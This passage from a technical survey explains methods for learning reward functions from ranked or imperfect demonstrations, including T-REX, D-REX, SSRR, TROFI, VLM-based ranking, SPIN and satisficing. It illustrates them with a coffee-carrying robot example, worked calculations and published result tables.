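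Even with this rule, two excerpts may come from parts of a task that have little in common. *SPLASH!* (2025), which develops a related method for long tasks against an opponent, suggests this as one reason T-REX does poorly in long games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. Two people carrying cups past a laptop are doing roughly the same thing halfway through, but two people tidying a kitchen may be doing different chores. Ranking their whole performances then provides little information about whether washing a pan well is better than wiping a table badly.

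### From the reward to a policy

A network that has seen only a few recordings can give an unfamiliar state a high score by accident, and reinforcement learning will then train the agent to reach that state. For the simulated robots, Brown and colleagues trained an *ensemble* of five networks on different random pairs, rescaled their outputs and averaged them. If one network gives an unfamiliar state a score of 6 and the other four give it 1, the average is 2. Averaging reduces errors that differ between networks, but it doesn't help if the ranking caused the same error in all five.

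They then ran PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on the averaged reward. For the robots, they added a fixed penalty for forceful movements, so the final reward did not come entirely from the ranking. The penalty alone did not make the robots walk, so the learned reward was still necessary. In the Atari games, they hid the score and the number of lives, because the network might otherwise have learned to predict the reward from the displayed score instead of from the play.

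### What T-REX achieved

Most of the demonstrations in the original experiments came from programs. Brown and colleagues saved copies of a program at various points in its training, recorded each copy in action and ranked the recordings by their true returns. In three simulated walking tasks, success meant covering more distance. From the nine worst recordings of a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, the best of which covered 12.5 units, T-REX learned a policy that covered 46.9. From better recordings, the best of which covered 89.9, it learned a policy that covered 143.4, while a policy trained on the true reward covered 199.1. T-REX failed with a four-legged robot called Ant when the best demonstration was fairly good. That demonstration covered 54.6 units, and the learned policy covered 7.3.

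The Atari results made the method well known. The next table compares the best of 12 machine-made demonstrations with T-REX policies trained on two kinds of ranking. One kind used the true scores, and the other came from paid workers who watched the recordings in pairs and picked the better one in each pair.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Accuracy of workers' ranking | T-REX, workers' ranking |
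|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beam Rider* | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63.0% | 3,457 |
| *Breakout* | 32 | 221 | 88.1% | 253 |
| *Enduro* | 84 | 587 | 58.6% | 0 |
| *Hero* | 13,235 | 0 | 77.6% | 3 |
| *Pong* | −6 | −2 | 79.6% | −13 |
| *Q\*bert* | 800 | 32,346 | 75.9% | 66,082 |
| *Seaquest* | 600 | 747 | 80.4% | 655 |
| *Space Invaders* | 600 | 1,033 | 84.7% | 1,005 |

With the true ranking, T-REX outperformed the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. In seven games, it also did better than GAIL and a version of behavioural cloning that doesn't need recorded actions. Each figure is the average score from the best of three training runs, so a typical run would probably do somewhat worse.

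The researchers also compared predicted and true returns on recordings better than any in the training data, because a high score doesn't prove that the learned reward is correct. The two agreed well in *Beam Rider*, *Breakout*, *Enduro*, *Seaquest* and *Space Invaders*, but less well in the other three games. In *Space Invaders*, the state with the highest learned reward had no aliens left and the player's barriers intact, although no demonstration had destroyed all the aliens. These checks provide more direct evidence about the reward than most experiments with imperfect demonstrations do.

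T-REX also needs relatively little human effort. Ranking 12 recordings takes at most 66 comparisons, all before training starts. An earlier method that combined demonstrations with questions asked during training used 3,400 answers and beat its best demonstration in only three of nine games. But its demonstrations were on average 38 times better than those T-REX received, which made them much harder to beat.

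A separate test used recordings of people who were new to the games. For each of five games, the researchers selected 12 recordings and ranked them by their true scores. T-REX beat the best novice in three games: *Q\*bert* (6,869 against 875), *Space Invaders* (1,092 against 470) and *Video Pinball* (20,000 against 4,210). It did worse than the best novice in *Ms Pacman* (551 against 1,360) and *Montezuma's Revenge* (0 against 2,600). Both games involve finding a way through a maze while balancing several aims.

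The novice test used human demonstrations with perfect rankings, while the test with paid workers used machine-made demonstrations with human rankings. Neither covered the case that matters most for the coffee robot, where people provide both the demonstrations and the ranking.

### How many wrong comparisons it tolerates

Brown and colleagues measured the effect of ranking mistakes by taking the nine worst recordings of a simulated one-legged hopper, listing them in the correct order and repeatedly swapping neighbours. T-REX performed fairly well until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order, or about five of the 36 pairs.

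The effect of wrong comparisons depends on which ones are wrong as well as how many. Suppose someone compares the three coffee recordings correctly except that they prefer B to C. The differences are (2, −1), (3, −2) and (−1, 1), and the first training step gives weights of (0.2, −0.1). Both weights still have the right sign because B and C are similar. If the person instead prefers A to C, the differences are (2, −1), (−3, 2) and (1, −1). These add up to zero, so the mistake cancels both correct answers and the weights don't change.

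Even the milder mistake does harm if training continues until the reward fits every comparison, because the only way to put B above C while keeping both above A is to give collisions a positive weight. With more recordings, such a reward would violate more correct comparisons, which makes a few mistakes harder to fit. This is probably part of why T-REX can tolerate noise.

The paid workers made many more mistakes than the hopper experiment introduced. They saw a short description of each game's goal and two videos side by side, and could answer that they weren't sure. The researchers collected six answers per pair, kept the most common one, and dropped pairs without a clear preference. This left 54 to 59 labels per game. The main text gives the labels' accuracy as 63% to 88%, but that range leaves out *Enduro*, where accuracy was 58.6%.

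T-REX still outperformed the best demonstration in five of the eight games. Label accuracy didn't predict success very well. T-REX did as well on *Beam Rider* with labels that were 63% accurate as with perfect ones, but it did worse on *Pong* with labels that were 80% accurate. The *Enduro* labels were close to the 50% accuracy expected from random choice, so they contained very little information, and T-REX unsurprisingly learned nothing useful from them.

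These tests don't cover cases where all the judges overlook the same thing. If all six people who compare a pair watch only the cup, their most common answer won't account for the laptop.

### Why a ranking contains more information

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) develops some theory for T-REX and introduces D-REX, which generates its own rankings by adding noise to a cloned policy.

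They point out that even a perfect demonstrator can leave a learner with a superficial reward. Suppose a person always takes a path well clear of a laptop, when they could instead pass near it or knock it off the table. A reward of 1 for the clear path and 0 for both alternatives explains this behaviour. But if a box later blocks the clear path, this reward gives a robot no reason to pass near the laptop rather than knock it off. Ranking all three paths rules this reward out, because the learned reward must then score passing near the laptop above knocking it off.

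They also give a condition under which a learned policy is certain to outperform the demonstrator:

best possible return − demonstrations' average return > f + 2e/(1 − γ)

Here e is the largest error of the learned reward in any state, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it is delayed. The term f is the largest difference, across all features, between the discounted total of a feature that the best policy collects and the total that the learned policy collects. The formula assumes that the absolute values of the learned weights add up to at most 1.

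If γ = 0.9, e = 0.01 and f = 0.3, the right-hand side is 0.3 + 0.02/0.1, or 0.5. A demonstrator who falls 0.6 short of the best possible return is then certain to do worse than the learned policy. One who falls 0.4 short may also do worse, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The condition helps explain the results for Ant and HalfCheetah, since a poor demonstrator leaves more room for improvement. But poor demonstrations may also increase e, because they contain little evidence about what good behaviour looks like. Nobody can check the condition for a real demonstrator, because calculating e requires the true reward. The condition also compares the policy with the average demonstration, which is easier to exceed than the best one. Rankings don't appear in the formula and help only by making e smaller.

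To explain how they do that, the paper treats each comparison as a constraint on the weights. Preferring B to A means that

weights · (features of B − features of A) > 0

so the true weights must lie on one side of a boundary. The paper calls the size of the set of weights that satisfy every constraint the *reward ambiguity*. It proves that a complete ranking of all policies leaves no more ambiguity than knowing the best policy, because the ranking includes every comparison with the best policy and many others besides.

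It then estimates how quickly the ambiguity shrinks. If each new constraint is a random one, it removes about half of the remaining wrong weights. Removing a share of x% therefore takes

k = log₂(1/(1 − x/100))

constraints. For 99% this is 6.6, so seven random comparisons are enough, and ten would remove 99.9%. The derivation assumes that only a tiny fraction of all possible weights are right and that there are very many constraints to draw from.

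Real comparisons don't remove this much because they aren't random constraints. Nobody can sample evenly from all true comparisons without knowing the true reward, and people can compare only the recordings they have. The coffee example has two features, so the direction of the weights is a point on a circle. Preferring B to A rules out half of the circle. Preferring C to B as well still leaves 45% of the circle, and preferring C to A adds nothing because it follows from the other two. Three random constraints would have left 12.5%.

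The three recordings carry so little information because distance and collisions improve together. Weights of (1, 0), which ignore collisions, fit the ranking with a loss of 0.49, lower than the 0.59 for (0.5, −0.5). But the two rewards rank a trajectory with six collisions over 90 cm differently against C: the first gives it a return of 9, above C's 5, while the second gives it 1.5, below C's 2.

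A fourth recording can resolve the ambiguity if it improves one feature at the expense of the other. Suppose D covers 60 cm with five collisions and the person ranks it between A and B. Only 8% of the circle is then consistent with the ranking, and that portion excludes rewards that ignore collisions. Adding D narrows the possible rewards far more than adding several recordings that fall between A and C. For the cup and the laptop, the most useful addition would be a recording in which the cup stays level but passes close to the laptop.

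### When correct comparisons lead to a wrong reward

Features that merely accompany good performance cause a more general version of this problem. If a person improves over an afternoon as the room gets darker, a dim room predicts a higher rank just as well as a steady cup does. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that a learner is more likely to infer the wrong reward when there are such irrelevant features, when preferences are noisy, or when it sees only part of the state. Optimising that reward tends to take the policy into situations unlike those in the training data, where the learned return is high but the true return is low.

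Kim and colleagues prove that the choice of comparisons can mislead T-REX even without noise or irrelevant features. Their construction has three actions, which could be the clear path, the near path and the crash. One demonstrator always takes the clear path. Two others take it once in 100 runs and otherwise take the near path. A fourth always crashes. The learner receives three correct comparisons, each ranking one of the first three demonstrators above the fourth.

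Suppose the learner divides one point of reward among the three paths and scores each person by their average reward. The correct reward gives the whole point to the clear path and has a loss of 1.69. Giving the whole point to the near path has a loss of only 1.33, because in two of the comparisons the higher-ranked person mostly took that path. T-REX therefore learns that passing near the laptop is best.

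The mistake comes from missing comparisons. If someone also ranks the first person above the second and the third, the correct reward has a loss of 2.32 and the wrong one has a loss of 3.94. Comparing good demonstrations only with terrible ones is easy for the judge, but it doesn't show which of the good ones is best.

T-REX also cannot learn from demonstrators who are equally good overall but skilled at different things, since it needs one recording to be better than the other. Kim and colleagues' feasible reward set works without a ranking but can use one if the judge also states a minimum margin. If B is better than A by at least 0.2 and C is better than B by at least 0.3, every reward left in the set must separate the best and worst behaviour by at least 0.5, which excludes a reward that scores all behaviour the same.

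### Ratings in place of comparisons

Comparing every pair of 50 recordings takes 1,225 judgements, while rating each recording takes only 50. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) introduce R4, a method that learns a reward from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". R4 replaces the pairwise loss with one that compares the order of the predicted returns with the order of the ratings. They report that it matched or outperformed existing rating-based and preference-based methods in simulated robot tasks, using both human and simulated ratings. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, its set of solutions is complete and minimal.

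Ratings are coarser than a full ranking. If someone sorts 12 recordings into three equal groups, the ratings order 48 of the 66 pairs and leave 18 tied. The ties are between recordings of similar quality, where judges are most likely to make mistakes, so losing those comparisons may do little harm.

T-REX itself can also learn from ratings, because it uses only the order they imply. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents based on Digital-Twin MDP* (2026) does this for business software agents. It derives rankings from scores, learns a reward with T-REX, and then trains a policy on stored records.

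### Learning the policy from stored data

The last step of the original T-REX requires a lot of practice. In the Atari games, each policy played 50 million frames. This is harmless in a simulator, but practicing with hot coffee next to a real laptop could damage the laptop. *Offline reinforcement learning* avoids practice by learning a policy from a fixed set of recordings. It normally needs a reward for every recorded step, which T-REX can supply.

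Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025), in *TROFI*, combined the two. Their method ranks some of the stored trajectories, trains a T-REX reward on them, uses it to label every step in the dataset and then trains a policy without any further contact with the environment. For the last stage they use an algorithm called TD3+BC, which chooses the policy that maximises the average of

λ × Q(state, policy's action) − (policy's action − recorded action)²

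Q estimates the future return after taking an action, and λ sets the weight of this estimate. The second term penalises actions that differ from the recorded ones, because Q can be badly wrong about actions missing from the data. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) criticises T-REX for optimising a fixed reward, since the policy may reach states that the demonstrations never covered. TROFI's penalty reduces this risk by keeping the policy close to recorded behaviour, but it limits how far the policy can improve on that behaviour.

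Sestini and colleagues tested TROFI on 12 standard datasets from simulated walking robots and one from a three-dimensional video game. TROFI's normalised scores added up to 1,051.9, compared with 1,026.4 for the same algorithm with the true reward and 616.4 for behavioural cloning. With a constant reward, the total was 468.1, so the learned reward contributed to TROFI's performance.

The apparent advantage over the true reward needs some caution, because the researchers reported the best result for each dataset from ranking 5, 10, 50 or 100% of the trajectories. If they had used the same percentage throughout, the total for the 12 robot datasets would have been between 960 and 987, slightly below the 992 for the true reward. This is still a good result, especially since 5% of one dataset is only ten trajectories.

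On some datasets TROFI did much better than the true reward, scoring 80.3 against 59.3 on one set of hopper recordings. Sestini and colleagues attribute this to how easily the algorithm can estimate Q. In the cases they examined, the reward that led to the better policy usually also gave estimates of Q closer to the actual future returns. On one HalfCheetah dataset, simply rescaling the true reward also improved performance. TROFI's reward can therefore be easier to optimise than the true reward without more accurately describing what people want.

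The video game provides weaker support, because behavioural cloning scored 33.8, almost as much as TROFI's 34.5. On difficult tasks with a simulated robot hand, such as hammering a nail and opening a door, TROFI scored a total of 128.4, far below behavioural cloning's 706.6. The learned reward probably did not cause the low score, since the same algorithm scored only 124.0 with the true reward. When the researchers kept TROFI's reward but switched to another offline algorithm, the total rose to 588.3.

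TROFI therefore needs a dataset that already contains good actions in the situations that matter, a learning algorithm that suits the task, and a ranking of at least a few trajectories that differ in quality. In these experiments, the researchers ranked trajectories by the true returns stored with the data rather than using human rankings. To imitate human mistakes, they moved a random 20% of the ranked trajectories out of place. The score fell from 92.5 to 90.0 on a HalfCheetah dataset and from 34.5 to 33.8 in the video game. The researchers expect human rankings to resemble the computed ones, but they left testing this to future work.

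## Getting rankings without asking people

T-REX needs only a short list of ranked recordings, but someone has to watch and compare them, and people make mistakes. Several methods use a rule instead of a person, such as that later attempts are better than earlier ones or that steady runs are better than shaky ones. These rules take almost no effort to apply, but the learned reward is only as good as the rule, so it is important to know when each rule fails.

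### Ranking by time

The easiest ranking to get is the order in which someone made the recordings. Using this order assumes that the demonstrator kept improving. Brown and colleagues tested this ranking with the simulated robots from their main T-REX experiments, sorting the same recordings by timestamp instead of by true return. The table shows how far each robot travelled.

| Robot and demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, time order |
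|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 |
| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 |
| Hopper, worst 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| Hopper, worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 |
| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

Learning from time order outperformed the best demonstration in seven of the eight cases, and it did better than learning from the true ranking about as often as it did worse. It failed only on Ant, where the true ranking also failed. But the demonstrator was a training algorithm, which improves fairly steadily, and the researchers had used the true returns to choose the recordings for each set.

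People improve less predictably. In Sakr and colleagues' studies, practice helped between sessions on different days but not within a session, and people also tire. Suppose someone passes the laptop at 10, 20, 30, 25 and 15 cm in five attempts, and more distance is better throughout this range. Ranking later attempts higher would get four of the ten pairs wrong. That is 40%, far more than the 15% or so that T-REX tolerated on the hopper. Comparing only recordings from different days would probably be safer.

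### Adding noise to a copy of the demonstrator

D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation) doesn't need a demonstrator who improves. Brown and colleagues designed it to create worse performances on purpose, so that the order is known in advance:

1. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to copy the demonstrations.
2. The clone performs the task many times at different noise levels. At noise level ε, each action is random with probability ε.
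3. Every run with less noise ranks above every run with more. Runs at the same level count as equal.
4. T-REX learns a reward from this ranking.
5. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on the reward.

For simulated robots, a single demonstration of 1,000 steps was enough to start from. The clone performed five runs at each of 20 noise levels, producing 100 ranked trajectories. The researchers dropped pairs of trajectories whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, because this made learning more stable. For Atari games, they used ten demonstrations and 20 runs at each of five noise levels.

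The method assumes that the clone is clearly better than random and that more noise makes it worse. A short calculation supports the second assumption. Let p be the probability that the clone picks the best action in any state. If there are many possible actions, a random one is almost never the best, so in a run of T steps

expected number of mistakes = T × (1 − p(1 − ε))

With p = 0.8 and T = 100, the clone makes on average 20 mistakes without noise, 60 at ε = 0.5 and 100 at ε = 1. In long runs the actual number stays close to the average, so runs with less noise nearly always contain fewer mistakes.

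This counts mistakes without considering how serious each one is. It also treats the clone as equally reliable everywhere and each state as independent of the last, although in practice one mistake can lead to a state that the demonstrations never covered, where more mistakes follow. For this case the paper gives an upper limit on how far the noisy clone can fall short of an expert. The limit rises with the noise, but that doesn't prove that performance falls. The experiments provide better evidence. In two robot tasks and seven Atari games, average performance dropped almost steadily from the clone's level to that of random play as noise increased.

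The next table compares average scores. The last column is for a policy that earned 1 point for every step it survived. The researchers tried this policy only on the Atari games.

| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | Survival reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 2,072 | 944 | 2,700 | – |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 973 | −116 | 85 | – |
| *Beam Rider* | 2,216 | 7,220 | 1,269 | 1,778 | 5,584 |
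| *Breakout* | 59 | 95 | 30 | 0.3 | 69 |
| *Enduro* | 134 | 248 | 83 | 62 | 0 |
| *Pong* | 14 | −9.5 | 8.6 | −3.4 | −5.3 |
| *Q\*bert* | 850 | 22,544 | 1,014 | 738 | 17,074 |
| *Seaquest* | 720 | 801 | 530 | 554 | 1 |
| *Space Invaders* | 930 | 1,123 | 427 | 365 | 624 |

D-REX outperformed the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks without any human ranking of the demonstrations. In six of the seven games, its worst episode was also better than the demonstrator's worst. The HalfCheetah result shows that the clone doesn't have to be good, because adding noise still produced a useful ranking even though the clone did much worse than the demonstration it copied.

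Some of these gains are less impressive than they look. Each figure for D-REX is the best of three training runs, and its scores on Hopper varied widely. The *Q\*bert* score comes from a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. The survival reward alone beat the best demonstration in three of the seven games. D-REX did learn more than how to stay alive, because it also succeeded in *Enduro* and *Seaquest*, where a player can survive by doing nothing. As in most of the T-REX experiments, the demonstrators were partly trained programs.

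### Where the noise misleads

Noise usually makes a clone worse, but in most of the Atari games tested, a clone with no noise could get stuck. In *Breakout*, for example, the player has to release a new ball after losing one, and a clone that always responds to the same screen in the same way may never do so. A little noise helped the clone continue, so the researchers set the lowest noise level at 0.02 instead of zero.

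The researchers also had to add some human judgement. Without it, the learned reward often gave a small bonus for staying alive, and the agent sometimes stayed at the start screen collecting it. They therefore added four recordings per game in which the player did nothing, and ranked them last. This is sensible for a game, but they acknowledge that doing nothing may be the best choice in very risky situations. A robot holding hot coffee may sometimes be in such a situation.

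D-REX has a more serious problem with features that the demonstrator neglected. It learns which features become more or less common as the noise increases, and it treats a feature that stays the same as irrelevant. Random jerks tip the cup, so D-REX would learn to penalise tipping. But suppose the clone has copied a habit of passing 5 cm from the laptop. With heavy noise, the arm mostly jitters around its starting point and never gets near the laptop. Closeness to the laptop is then more common in the higher-ranked runs, so D-REX may reward it.

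The person's original demonstrations can't correct this mistake, because D-REX never compares them with anything better. Adding noise only produces examples of worse behavior, so the learner has to extrapolate to judge behavior better than the demonstrator's.

### Fitting the curve between noise and performance

D-REX uses the order of the noise levels but not how much performance differs between them. A robot might cope when a quarter of its actions are random but fail completely when half are. In *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020), Chen, Paleja and Gombolay estimate these differences and use them to train the reward.

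Their method, SSRR, starts by running AIRL, the adversarial form of IRL, on the demonstrations to get a rough reward and a policy. The policy then performs the task at various noise levels, and the rough reward scores every run. The learner fits an S-shaped curve to these scores:

σ(ε) = c / (1 + exp(−k(ε − x₀))) + y₀

Here c sets the height of the curve, k its steepness and direction, x₀ its midpoint and y₀ its base. The learner then trains a new reward so that each run's return matches the curve, by minimising the average of

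(return of the run − σ(ε))²

Suppose the fitted values are c = 10, k = −10, x₀ = 0.5 and y₀ = 0. The curve gives returns of 9.9 with no noise, 9.2 at ε = 0.25 and 5.0 at ε = 0.5. Raising ε from 0 to 0.25 lowers the return by 0.7, and raising it from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers it by 4.2, but D-REX would label both changes simply as worse. The curve also smooths out errors in the rough reward. If the rough reward gives one run at ε = 0.25 a score of 12, the target for that run is still 9.2.

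In simulation, the learned reward had a correlation of about 0.95 with the true reward, compared with about 0.75 for earlier work. The resulting policies did about 200% better than the demonstrations and about 90% better than earlier methods. A real robot also learned a topspin stroke in table tennis, and it returned the ball 32% faster and with 40% more topspin than in the user's demonstrations. The robot result is valuable because a person gave the demonstrations, but the task is a favourable case because random movements clearly spoil both speed and spin.

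SSRR assumes that the rough reward is right on average at each noise level. If it isn't, the curve has the wrong shape and the error carries over to the final reward. *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021) shows the effect on Ant, where the final reward had a correlation of 0.970 with the true reward when SSRR started from a modified version of AIRL, but only 0.615 with the ordinary version.

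The 2021 paper also identifies two weaknesses of noise itself. Noise has little effect while the robot is idle, so two runs at the same noise level can differ greatly in quality. Noise also can't make a policy worse than random. A random HalfCheetah stays roughly where it is, and one that runs backwards does worse, but no amount of noise will produce a good example of running backwards.

Chen and colleagues therefore tried to produce worse policies by handicapping the learner. They gave AIRL one, three, six or ten demonstrations, varied the size of its networks, or penalised the policy network's weights so that most shrank towards zero. Each setting gave a different policy, and they assumed that a greater handicap gave a worse policy.

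On HalfCheetah, the weight penalty led to a reward with a correlation of 0.996 and a policy that scored 8,022, compared with 2,853 for SSRR with noise and 1,246 for the best demonstration. On Ant, however, all three handicaps led to policies that scored about 950, below the average demonstration (1,298) and far below SSRR with noise (3,944). One reason may be that the assumed order was wrong. Chen and colleagues found that weight penalty settings of 1 and 100 gave good policies, while a setting of 10 gave random behaviour.

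The researchers call these results preliminary and doubt that any one way of making policies worse will suit every task. A user would have to choose a method without knowing the true reward. The researchers had an easier choice, because they trained policies on the learned rewards that correlated best with the true one.

### Asking a vision-language model

A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text, so it can compare recordings in place of a person. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) describes RL-VLM-F, an influential method of this kind. RL-VLM-F gives the VLM a written description of the task and one frame from each of two performances, and the VLM picks the better frame. The method then fits a Bradley–Terry reward to these choices, as in T-REX.

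The method assumes that the model's choices, given the description, agree with the person's. A single frame can easily leave out the difference that matters. If both frames show the cup standing safely at its destination, they don't show that one arm brushed past the laptop on the way. Comparing longer segments helps if they include the moment when the arm passes the laptop.

*PRIMT* (2025) compared model choices with labels from human experts. It used a VLM to judge images and a language model to judge text descriptions of the same trajectories, because the VLM was better at spatial details and the language model was expected to be better at changes over time. The VLM's accuracy generally rose as the trajectories became easier to tell apart visually, so it should distinguish passes at 5 cm and 30 cm more reliably than passes at 25 cm and 30 cm. This pattern of errors is fairly harmless because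 swapping two similar recordings distorts a T-REX reward much less than swapping the best and the worst. But small visual differences can have large consequences, as when a cup just touches the laptop instead of just missing it.

Some methods make the training more tolerant of wrong labels. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) lets the model answer that neither segment is better. It also describes an alternative to T-REX's loss, the *mean absolute error*, which for a correctly or incorrectly labelled pair is

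1 − P(labelled order)

where P is the probability that the current reward gives to the order in the label. If P is 1%, T-REX's logarithmic loss is 4.6 and the absolute error is 0.99. The effect on training differs even more. With the logarithmic loss, a label with P = 1% changes the difference in returns about twice as strongly as a label with P = 50%. With the absolute error, it has only about a twenty-fifth of the effect. The learner therefore largely ignores labels that contradict what it has already learned. This is useful when the wrong labels are scattered, but if the first labels taught the wrong reward, the learner will ignore later corrections too.

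*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* makes the case for having the model rank several trajectories at once. The *Plackett–Luce model* extends the Bradley–Terry formula to such lists. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the trajectories, then the best of those left, and so on. If three trajectories have returns of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of the correct ranking is

e²/(e² + e¹ + e⁰) × e¹/(e¹ + e⁰) = 0.67 × 0.73 = 49%

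compared with 17% for a random order. Earlier theoretical work found that learning from whole rankings uses data more efficiently than splitting them into independent pairs. That work mostly assumed that people supplied the rankings, though, and *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* notes that it is less clear whether the benefit carries over to rankings by a VLM.

*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) presents PLARE, a method that doesn't learn a reward. It uses Google's Gemini to choose between pairs of segments from an unlabelled dataset, then trains a policy directly on the choices. On a set of simulated manipulation tasks, PLARE did better than earlier methods that used vision-language models to produce rewards. But without a learned reward, nobody can check what Gemini's choices implied about the laptop before the robot starts moving.

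Unlike rankings based on time or noise, VLM rankings don't depend on what the demonstrator was paying attention to, so a model might rank a wide path above a close one even if the person forgot about the laptop. But it could just as easily miss an individual preference. Someone who likes the arm to keep exactly 15 cm away would have to include that in the description, and remembering to do so is already much of the work the ranking was meant to save.

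### Ranking a person's answer above the model's own

For language models, the usual demonstration is an answer written by a person. Some training methods create comparisons by treating every human-written answer as better than the model's own answer to the same question. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), introduced in 2024, works in rounds. At the start of each round the current model answers all the questions. The new model then learns to minimise log(1 + exp(−m)), where

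m = λ × [log(P_new(human answer) / P_old(human answer)) − log(P_new(own answer) / P_old(own answer))]

P_old and P_new are the probabilities that the old and new models give to an answer, and λ controls how strongly the new model moves away from the old one. At first the two models are identical, so the margin m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the new model doubles the probability of the human answer and halves the probability of its own answer, then with λ = 1, m is 1.39 and the loss drops to 0.22.

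As with GAIL, training in theory ends when the learner's output is indistinguishable from the demonstrations. This is a good outcome as long as the demonstrator is better than the model.

Suppose people answer 80% of a set of questions correctly and the model answers 60% correctly, with independent mistakes. Only the person is right in 32% of pairs, and only the model is right in 12%. Ranking the person's answer above the model's therefore favors the correct answer in 73% of the pairs where only one is right. If the model improves to 90%, only the person is right in 8% of pairs and only the model is right in 18%. The same rule now favors the wrong answer in 69% of the pairs where only one is right, and further training would pull the model back towards 80%.

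The same training also rewards whatever else distinguishes human answers, such as their length or typing errors. When answers can be checked, as in arithmetic, ranking them by correctness is better than ranking them by who wrote them. When they are hard to check, someone has to compare a sample of human and model answers without knowing which are which. If the model's answers are preferred about half the time, ranking human answers above them is no longer useful.

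A robot arm would face the same limit. Once it passes the laptop more safely than the person did, ranking the person's recordings above its own teaches it to pass closer again.

### Beating the demonstrations on every feature

A learner can aim to do better than the demonstrator without ranking anything. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Rushit Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) builds on Herbert Simon's theory of *satisficing*, which says that people facing a hard task settle for behaviour that is good enough. On this view, a demonstration shows what the person would accept, so they should also accept a robot that does at least as well in every respect that matters.

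The method needs a list of *cost features*, measurements that the person would want to be low. For each one, it calculates

max(0, α × (robot's cost − demonstration's cost) + 1)

The sum over all features is the *subdominance*. It is zero only when the robot beats the demonstration on every feature by a margin of at least 1/α. The learner adjusts α for each feature during training.

Suppose a person spills 4 ml of coffee and keeps the arm near the laptop for 6 seconds, while the robot spills 2 ml and stays near the laptop for 7 seconds. With α = 1 for both features, the spill contributes max(0, −2 + 1) = 0 to the subdominance and the laptop contributes 1 + 1 = 2. Spilling even less wouldn't lower the subdominance, so the robot has to spend less time near the laptop. At 5 seconds, the subdominance is zero. The robot's run is then better under any reward that penalises both features, whatever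 their weights, so the learner doesn't need to know how the person would trade one against the other.

Once the robot beats a careless demonstration by the required margin, that demonstration stops affecting training, so nobody has to label it as poor. But a poor demonstration still counts on any feature where it is good, because each feature is compared separately. If one person barely spills but lingers near the laptop, and another spills more but keeps well clear, the robot tries to match the first on spilling and the second on distance. This helps when people neglect a feature, since a few of them will usually do well on it by luck. One version of the method compares short stretches instead of whole trajectories, starting the robot from random points along a demonstration.

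The number of demonstrations that still affect training also gives an estimate of how well the policy will do on new ones. If 12 of 100 demonstrations still influence at least one feature, the policy should be acceptable for at least 88% of new demonstrations on average. This guarantee assumes that the new demonstrations come from the same source as the old ones and that the features meet some technical conditions.

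Shah and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, using 100 demonstrations per task from partly trained programs. The table gives average true returns for the version that practises in the simulator. The T-REX columns show results with the ordinary neural network and with a weighted sum of the same cost features. Both versions of T-REX received quality ratings on four levels, which the new method didn't use.

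| Task | Demonstrations | T-REX, network | T-REX, cost features | Subdominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 116 | 199 | 199 | 198 |
| Lunar Lander | 113 | −171 | 195 | 268 |
| Hopper | 858 | 1,335 | 2,657 | 1,470 |
| HalfCheetah | 686 | 1,017 | 1,535 | 1,591 |
| Walker | 891 | 20 | 90 | 1,688 |
| Lunar Lander, human demonstrations | 173 | −569 | −310 | 193 |

They also measured how often each policy was at least as good as a demonstration on every cost feature. The subdominance policies managed this between 1.03 and 2.64 times as often as a randomly chosen demonstration did, while T-REX almost never did. On Cartpole, T-REX balanced the pole nearly perfectly but moved the cart around much more than the demonstrators had. A person might well object to the extra movement, which the return doesn't reflect. The measure favours the subdominance policies, which were trained on the same cost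 features.

The human data came from non-experts who landed the spacecraft with a game controller. None of the established methods learned to land it well from these recordings. The best of them, behavioural cloning, scored −75. The subdominance policy scored 193, which is much better than that but only slightly above the human average of 173 and well below the best human landing of 303. The other versions of the method, including those that compared short stretches, all scored below the human average.

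Someone has to choose the cost features and know that lower is better for each. If the list includes the time taken, the robot will try to be faster than people who were slow on purpose because the coffee was hot. Shah and colleagues also tried learning the features, but that version needs pairwise preferences between demonstrations, so it depends on rankings again. It scored −487 on the human data. The standard version produces a policy and no reward function, so the feature list is the main record of what the robot is trying to do. If the list omits the laptop, the robot could beat every demonstration on spilling, speed and smoothness while passing closer to the laptop than anyone had.

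## Finding the features that the demonstrations leave undetermined

Even when distance to the laptop is on the learner's list of features, the demonstrations may contain no usable evidence about it. If the person passed the laptop at erratic distances, an ordinary learner will infer that the distance hardly matters. The learner needs a way to detect that the evidence is missing.

### A separate rationality coefficient for each feature

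The standard Boltzmann model has a single β, which makes a person equally reliable about everything. Beliaev and Pedarsani fit one β for each person, and Merker and colleagues use one for each feature:

P(trajectory) is proportional to exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + … + βₖθₖφₖ)

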